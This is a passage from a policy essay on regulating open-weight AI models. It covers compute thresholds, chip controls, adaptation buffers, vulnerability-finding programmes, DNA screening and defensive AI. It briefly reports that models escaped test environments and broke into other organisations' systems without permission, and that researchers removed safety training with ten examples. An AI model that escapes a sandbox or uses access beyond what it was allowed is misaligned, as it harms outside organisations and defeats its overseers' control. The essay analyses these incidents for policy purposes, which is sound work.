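These checks would be useful if companies carried them out well, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring them. The auditors also report to the board, so the public may never learn what they find. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

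The same day, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

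Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges", and he wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He was working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks.

A federal law that replaced state AI laws could reduce protection if it were weaker than they are. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. A later Senate draft would also have overridden them, but it included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and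 Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. The Congress elected in November may be more willing to pass such rules. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that the rules would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

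### When weak rules lower safety

A compulsory safeguard can do harm if it falls on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a mathematical model with two players. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
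2. The generalist decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance, or drops out.
3. The specialist decides how much to add to each, or drops out.
4. They sell the product and share the revenue.

In the simplest version, each unit of safety or performance brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the players split equally. Adding an amount *x* of either costs *x*².

Without regulation, each player adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost a player more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist earns 0.25 from safety and spends 0.0625, a net gain of about 0.19. It would gain only 0.125 by leaving safety to the specialist, who would still add just 0.25 units.

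Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have at least 0.4 units of safety and sets no minimum for the generalist. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4. The generalist then earns 0.2 without spending anything, which is slightly more than before. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

| Minimum safety required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's net gain from safety | Specialist's net gain from safety |
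|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 in the finished product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 in the finished product | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 from the generalist and 0.6 in the finished product | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With these values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.6 makes it safer, but the specialist pays for all of it and stays in business only because it also earns money from performance. In the last row, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust it to do so without a rule.

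Laufer and colleagues proved that at least one weak rule for the specialist backfires whenever costs rise in this way and both players would have invested in safety and performance without it. A minimum for the generalist alone never backfires. Minimums slightly above what each player would have chosen improve safety and both players' profits, as long as the costs of safety and performance don't affect each other too strongly.

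Unlike this model, the real market has many competing generalists and specialists, some of whom break the rules. The model also assumes that specialists can only add safety, but real ones sometimes reduce it when they retrain an AI system. In the model, a developer who gives away weights and receives none of the specialists' revenue has no financial reason to invest in safety, so there is no investment for a weak rule to undermine.

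The EU AI Act imposes duties on both model developers and companies that use AI in high-risk products, although the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A government that can't enforce its rules against a foreign generalist can regulate only the specialists at home. The model suggests that such a government should set either a high standard or none, though a high standard is expensive for its own companies.

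### Who stays out of reach

European law applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no European customers, staff or property. Private contracts are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbade military use, yet the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

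Thresholds based on computing power also miss some capable models. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but California has no equivalent power under SB 53.

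People who remove a model's safeguards are even less likely to come under these rules. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that European guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification is significant. They suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. But in one experiment, researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

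A lower threshold would cover these changes, but also huge numbers of students and small companies who adapt models for ordinary purposes. It makes more sense to regulate what the modified model is for, as the nudification ban does, or to hold companies liable for the products they build on it. Gomes acknowledges that liability gives companies an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

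A law can affect what AI is available to somebody planning a terrorist attack, if the companies that build and distribute models obey it. It won't deter the attacker, since the attack itself carries a much heavier punishment than breaking an AI regulation.

### Controlling chips, weights and releases

Some proposals would limit who can build or obtain the strongest models. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to control than software. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%.

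Smugglers get around these controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That was less than a day's sales for Nvidia, but at about $30,000 each it would buy more than 5,000 chips, over twice as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Export controls can make it hard for a foreign developer to match the largest American projects, but they may not prevent it from building a dangerous model.

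Governments could also require chips that produce a signed record of a training run as proof of how they were used, or that cannot be used in a very large run without permission. This would need the cooperation of every important chipmaker, because developers who wanted to avoid the controls would buy from any company that refused.

Controls on computing power do little good if someone can steal the finished weights. The Code of Practice therefore requires developers to protect them, and Warner's bill would have let the new board set security controls. These rules cannot help once a developer publishes the weights.

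Özcan and colleagues propose deciding before each model's release how openly to share it, based on its risks and the evidence that its safeguards work. A developer could publish a harmless model freely but would have to restrict access to one that might help people make weapons. They observe that one company can currently freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

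The most drastic proposal is to ban certain systems altogether. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A national ban would protect a country from its own developers but not from foreign ones.

### The objection from concentrated power

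Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks that restrictions could be more dangerous than the models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes the argument in four steps:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. A government that insists on safety must therefore keep the full model away from the public and allow access only through a restricted service.
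2. People inside the company that owns the full model then have far more power than everyone outside it.
3. Anyone who wants that power will try to steal the weights, train another model, or get a senior job at the company or the agency that regulates it.
4. The most powerful technology ends up with people who are very rich or unscrupulous, and they may become more powerful than any state.

Howard thinks licensing makes this worse because established companies can influence the licensing agency and keep out competitors. He would rather hold people liable for harmful uses, require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. He also thinks wide access to AI would let many more experts find and counter threats.

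The worry about power is well founded, because existing laws do far more to protect people from a company's customers than from its leaders. The White House accord relies on committees of the companies' own boards. Outside audits and whistleblower protections would help, but a government that wanted to misuse a model might not enforce them.

Howard also claims, less convincingly, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does no harm until someone uses it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, before OpenAI had released them. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Testing is arguably a kind of use, but rules that applied only to finished products would still not cover these incidents.

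Howard also considers limits on computing power unenforceable, because people can connect gaming computers over the internet to train a model together. Home connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre, so this is a poor way to compete with the largest projects, but it is a more serious problem for rules that try to cover every capable model. Enforcing such rules might require governments to monitor personal computers, which even a leading proponent of chip-based rules considers ethically unacceptable.

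His preference for regulating use conflicts with Laufer and colleagues' result if the rules are weak and apply only to specialists. Regulating use works better when the harmful use is easy to define and the user is easy to identify, as with a hospital that buys diagnostic software but not with an anonymous hacker.

### Would restrictions move the danger elsewhere?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned about countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for AI. Open-weight models let other countries adapt AI to their own languages and institutions without sending their data to a foreign company. If richer countries restricted these models without offering an alternative, he expects more unofficial use, greater dependence on foreign cloud services,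 and a move to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people were using AI.

His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. Besides the smuggled chips, he cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But employees who secretly use a chatbot to write emails are not attackers, and the survey does not measure how many people obeyed the rule. Like safeguards on a single model, a restriction can reduce harm even if some people evade it.

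Gomes also argues that restricting downloads misses the real weakness, because researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through the companies' own retraining services. That is a good reason to regulate those services as well, but a company can inspect the retraining data and close the account, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the model.

He proposes keeping the weights open and building the safeguards into the chips. An international body, somewhat like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would check compliance. Countries without large data centres would keep their access, and regulators could still detect dangerous activity. But the chips already in use lack these features, and many smaller models run on ordinary computers. The plan also depends on the kind of monitoring that Howard fears.

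Restrictions would harm poorer countries much less if they covered only the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, so a rule that restricted only the largest would leave plenty of models for schools, clinics and local businesses. But size is only a rough guide to danger, and small models keep gaining abilities that once required large ones, so regulators would have to keep testing what the models can do.

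## What protects people from a model without safeguards?

Laws will not remove every unprotected model from circulation, but an attacker needs more than a model. A fraudulent email has to get past a spam filter and convince its reader, and a would-be bioterrorist has to buy materials and do difficult laboratory work. Defences at these later stages don't depend on AI developers' cooperation.

### Is safety a property of a model?

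Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside models. Whether an answer is dangerous usually depends on how someone uses it, which the model cannot check. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email's text might mention only an urgent project deadline, and the criminal never has to show the model the link or file. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses check the links and files themselves, and they also catch phishing emails that people wrote without a model.

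Propagandists can exploit the same gap by asking a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards. According to research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, true but misleading social media posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a well-protected model did the harmless parts of a harmful project, which also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

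The argument fails when the output is itself the harm. An AI-generated image of child sexual abuse is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to make one. They originally also made an exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is worthwhile, because users lose much less than they would if models refused to write any emails. This concession applies more widely than they suggest, because a model can refuse a request without information about the user's purpose if few people have a good reason to make it.

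In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe objects to any blanket rule about where safety measures belong. O'Keefe argues that some work best inside the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly one of emphasis, since they don't consider safety training useless.

AI agents have also weakened the claim that models lack context. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said developers should watch for fully automated cyberattacks. A model that carries out such an attack handles the stolen passwords and the victim's files, so it has far more evidence of what is going on than a model that writes one email. That evidence still isn't conclusive, because companies hire people to test their networks by breaking into them in the same way.

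For closed models, Narayanan and Kapoor favour looking for misuse after it happens. An analyst who can read hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a filter that judges each request separately. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor misuse and report it. That requirement would not cover people who run a model on their own computers, and only defences further downstream can stop them. Those defences are expensive for everyone else, as they admit, and the law provides no way to make AI developers pay their share.

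### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for finding defences against models without safeguards. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. It divides a harmful event into five stages: someone develops an AI system, the system spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and access rules act before the first two stages, and adaptation acts before the last three.

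One example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, steals secret documents and sells them to a foreign government.

| Type of measure | What it reduces | Examples for the arms manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts at harmful use | Make employees' contact details harder to find; punish offenders reliably enough to deter others |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Warn staff about suspicious emails; require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files |
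| Remedy | The damage after a success | Keep some false documents on the servers; make it less attractive for experts to work for the foreign government |

Several modest measures can together give strong protection. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to do harm with AI, 4% of them succeed, and half of the successes do serious damage, which makes 20 serious cases. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate, and remedy halves the share of successes that do serious damage, the number falls to 2.5. These measures also make developers' choices less important. A model safeguard that stopped a fifth of the attempts would prevent four serious cases a year without these measures, but only 0.5 with them. The benefit of combining measures is probably smaller than this example suggests, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get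 past the others.

Adaptation can also limit the damage from a single attack. dynomight imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb, and calculates that a large American warhead would cause heavy damage within about 3 kilometres. If Americans were spread evenly across the continental United States, about 1,200 people would be inside that circle. In Manhattan, there would be roughly 670 times as many. But spreading everyone out would mean giving up cities, and dynomight doubts that anything similar would work against an AI much cleverer than people. For example, if a government divided its population into isolated groups to contain an engineered virus, the AI might make a virus that birds could carry.

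Society usually adapts slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even after people widely understood them. Society has much less time to adapt to AI, because a new ability can spread to many more people within months.

### Why abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that matching an existing AI model gets cheaper every year because a dollar buys more computing power and better methods need less of it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

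The computing power that a dollar bought for AI doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching the same performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that pace, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million to match after one year and $620,000 after four. The cost of training language models has fallen at a roughly similar pace. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

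As the cost of a given level of AI performance falls, more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Falling costs also produce a performance effect, in which the biggest spenders get better models for the same money. The leading developers therefore tend to stay ahead and discover dangerous abilities first, but others gain those abilities later. They gain them much sooner if a developer publishes its model's weights.

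The AI policy researcher Helen Toner concludes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first governments could guard the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even existing nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although uranium is a physical material that governments can track.

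Toner still sees value in delay. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this delay using a general index of AI ability published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

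By 3 December the gap for Kimi had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day gap at release matters more to anyone who has to prepare for a particular ability, since attackers could download a model at that level after 4 November. The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

A general index may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the leading models on its general index since January 2026. But on its index of hacking ability, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

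AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on two kinds of test of an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it performed about as well as closed models released 4 months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost 7 months earlier. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

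These measurements have weaknesses that could bias them in either direction. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated network also had nobody defending it. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are.

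Past gaps also may not predict how quickly open-weight models will match a sudden advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. British and American government testers later found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still well below the latest closed models, according to Aspen Digital.

### What the delay is worth

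Safeguards on a closed model can delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. How much this delay protects people depends on how long defences take to deploy. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, and defenders start work at once on a defence that takes 14 months to deploy. If the model has no safeguards, attackers can use the ability for all 14 months. If its safeguards hold and open-weight models catch up after 8 months, attackers can use it for only the last 6.

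| Months until open models catch up | Months to deploy the defence | Exposed months without safeguards on closed models | Exposed months with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The safeguards shorten the exposure by no more than the lag. An 8-month lag removes more than half of the exposure if the defence takes 14 months, but only 13% if it takes five years.

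Many defences reach people gradually, which makes the delay more valuable. If organisations install a defence at a steady rate over the 14 months, 57% of them have it when the open-weight model appears. Average exposure across all organisations falls from 7 months to about 1.3, because the safeguards hold while most organisations are still unprotected. The organisations that install the defence last benefit least, and attackers may well look for them.

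Toner suggests two ways to gain more time. Developers can delay the release of open-weight models that match the frontier, and tamper resistance could add to this delay if it held. Researchers can predict dangerous abilities earlier. In the first row of the table, defenders who started work 6 months before the closed model gained the ability would finish just as the open-weight models caught up, leaving no exposed period.

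The buffer can also disappear without warning. One of Toner's examples is a new technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She thinks the strategy might fail if AI advances so quickly that several new dangers arrive together, or if operators of power grids and other essential services can't change their security in time. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the delay would end for whoever obtained them.

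### How defenders have used the time

The best evidence so far comes from computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. About 50 partners took part at first, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic described one case in which the model found a way to forge the digital certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used the method to run a convincing copy of a bank's website, but developers have since fixed the flaw.

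Outsiders can't easily see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, but Anthropic publishes figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which companies everywhere build into their products. The table compares the figures recorded in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with those Anthropic published in November (Anthropic, 2026).

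| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

Projects fixed 532 flaws in a little over five months. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 would take almost four years, while open-weight models are only months behind at hacking. This comparison is too pessimistic in some respects, since Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws and may not know about every fix. But fixes also don't protect anyone until users install them.

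VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among nearly 38,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German AI news site, explains that 217 is the number of findings with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public list. The figure of 629 also includes fixes by projects that never replied to Anthropic's report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in doubting a competitor's findings, but the number of fixes is small by either count.

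VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That doesn't follow, because attackers should have little opportunity to exploit a flaw that defenders find and fix first.

The complaint about workload is more convincing. Open-source software maintainers are often volunteers, and they have to check each report before acting on it. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, received five findings that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. Hours of checking showed that only one was a real weakness, and it was minor. Anthropic later offered projects an automatic scanner, and nearly 5,000 of its reports went to maintainers without human review, at the projects' request. Of 34 published reports to curl, its developers rejected 19, judged six to be minor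 and had yet to assess nine. In late October, curl began requiring people to post reports of low and medium severity publicly because so many were arriving.

Anthropic says that finding flaws has become far easier, and that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and fix them. Rushing the fixes is risky, because a poorly tested fix can break the software it should protect. Early access to a stronger model therefore shortens only part of the 14 months in the example. Money for maintainers, testers and the staff who install updates might protect more people than a better model would.

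Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, considers this overstated. He points out that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

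### Screening DNA orders

Stronger AI may help defenders much less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers could have an advantage there that defenders could not overcome even with better models. Scientists can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update, because they first have to test it and produce enough doses. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that each work against many viruses, and stricter checks on who can buy essential materials.

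DNA is one of those materials. Laboratories order it from companies that build it to a customer's design. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening may still stop an attacker who has all the necessary instructions from an unprotected AI model.

Many of the largest DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to screen orders. Membership is voluntary, so suppliers can omit screening just as developers can omit safeguards from AI models. If suppliers with 80% of the market screen effectively, an attacker who chooses a supplier at random by market share has an 80% chance of being screened, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them instead.

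Suppliers that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the pieces. An attacker would still have had to assemble the pieces into a working virus, which takes considerable skill. But the number of suppliers that screen is a poor measure of protection if a simple disguise gets past most of them.

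American rules have relied on the government's buying power. Under a framework that followed President Biden's 2023 order on AI, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. The rule did not bind a terrorist without federal funding, so it could protect people only by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen everyone. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Neither president's order by itself required suppliers to screen orders from private customers.

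A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders would remove the easiest way around the checks, at least within one country. Regular test orders from the authorities would be just as important, because a supplier can meet a legal requirement to screen with a weak screening program. Unlike AI developers, DNA suppliers ship a physical product, so a government can inspect their premises and stop parcels at the border.

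### Could a safe AI guard against unsafe ones?

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to build defensive AI from their most advanced models. Since widely available models lag behind these, the defenders' AI might find and fix a weakness before the attackers' AI can exploit it. Some people go further and argue that the best models could always protect against anything weaker. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but can only be one part of a larger effort.

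dynomight's objection is that a guardian AI may lose because of the restrictions that make it safe. Whether it does depends partly on how much they slow it down. Suppose the restrictions reduce a guardian to the level of an unrestricted model from two months earlier. If unprotected models are six months behind the frontier, the guardian is still four months ahead of them. But if they are only three months behind and the restrictions cost four months, the guardian is weaker than the models it is meant to stop. And if the unsafe system belongs to a careless developer that is itself at the frontier, the guardian has no lead to begin with.

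Restrictions handicap a guardian AI much more when it has to respond to an attack in progress than when it looks for flaws beforehand. An AI that can only answer questions could not win a fight, as dynomight rightly says, but it can still read a program and point out its flaws weeks before an attack, with access to code that the attacker may not have. During an attack, if the guardian needs a person's approval for each step, an attacker's AI that needs no approval can act many times before the guardian responds. Project Glasswing has already had a mild version of this problem, since human review of the findings is both a precaution and the main cause of delay.

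A guardian able to stop every unsafe AI would need far more freedom and power. dynomight imagines one that controls all weapons systems, monitors living things across the world, and can release a harmless virus to counteract an engineered plague. A mistake in the guardian's design could cause the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. Whoever could change its instructions would also have the concentrated power that Howard fears.

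Defensive AI with narrower tasks, such as repairing software or spotting outbreaks, avoids most of these dangers. It offers much less protection against an AI far more capable than people, such as the careless neighbour's AI in dynomight's story. Toner has the same reservation about adaptation in general. People have long experience of adjusting to criminals' use of new tools, but no experience of living with machines cleverer than they are.
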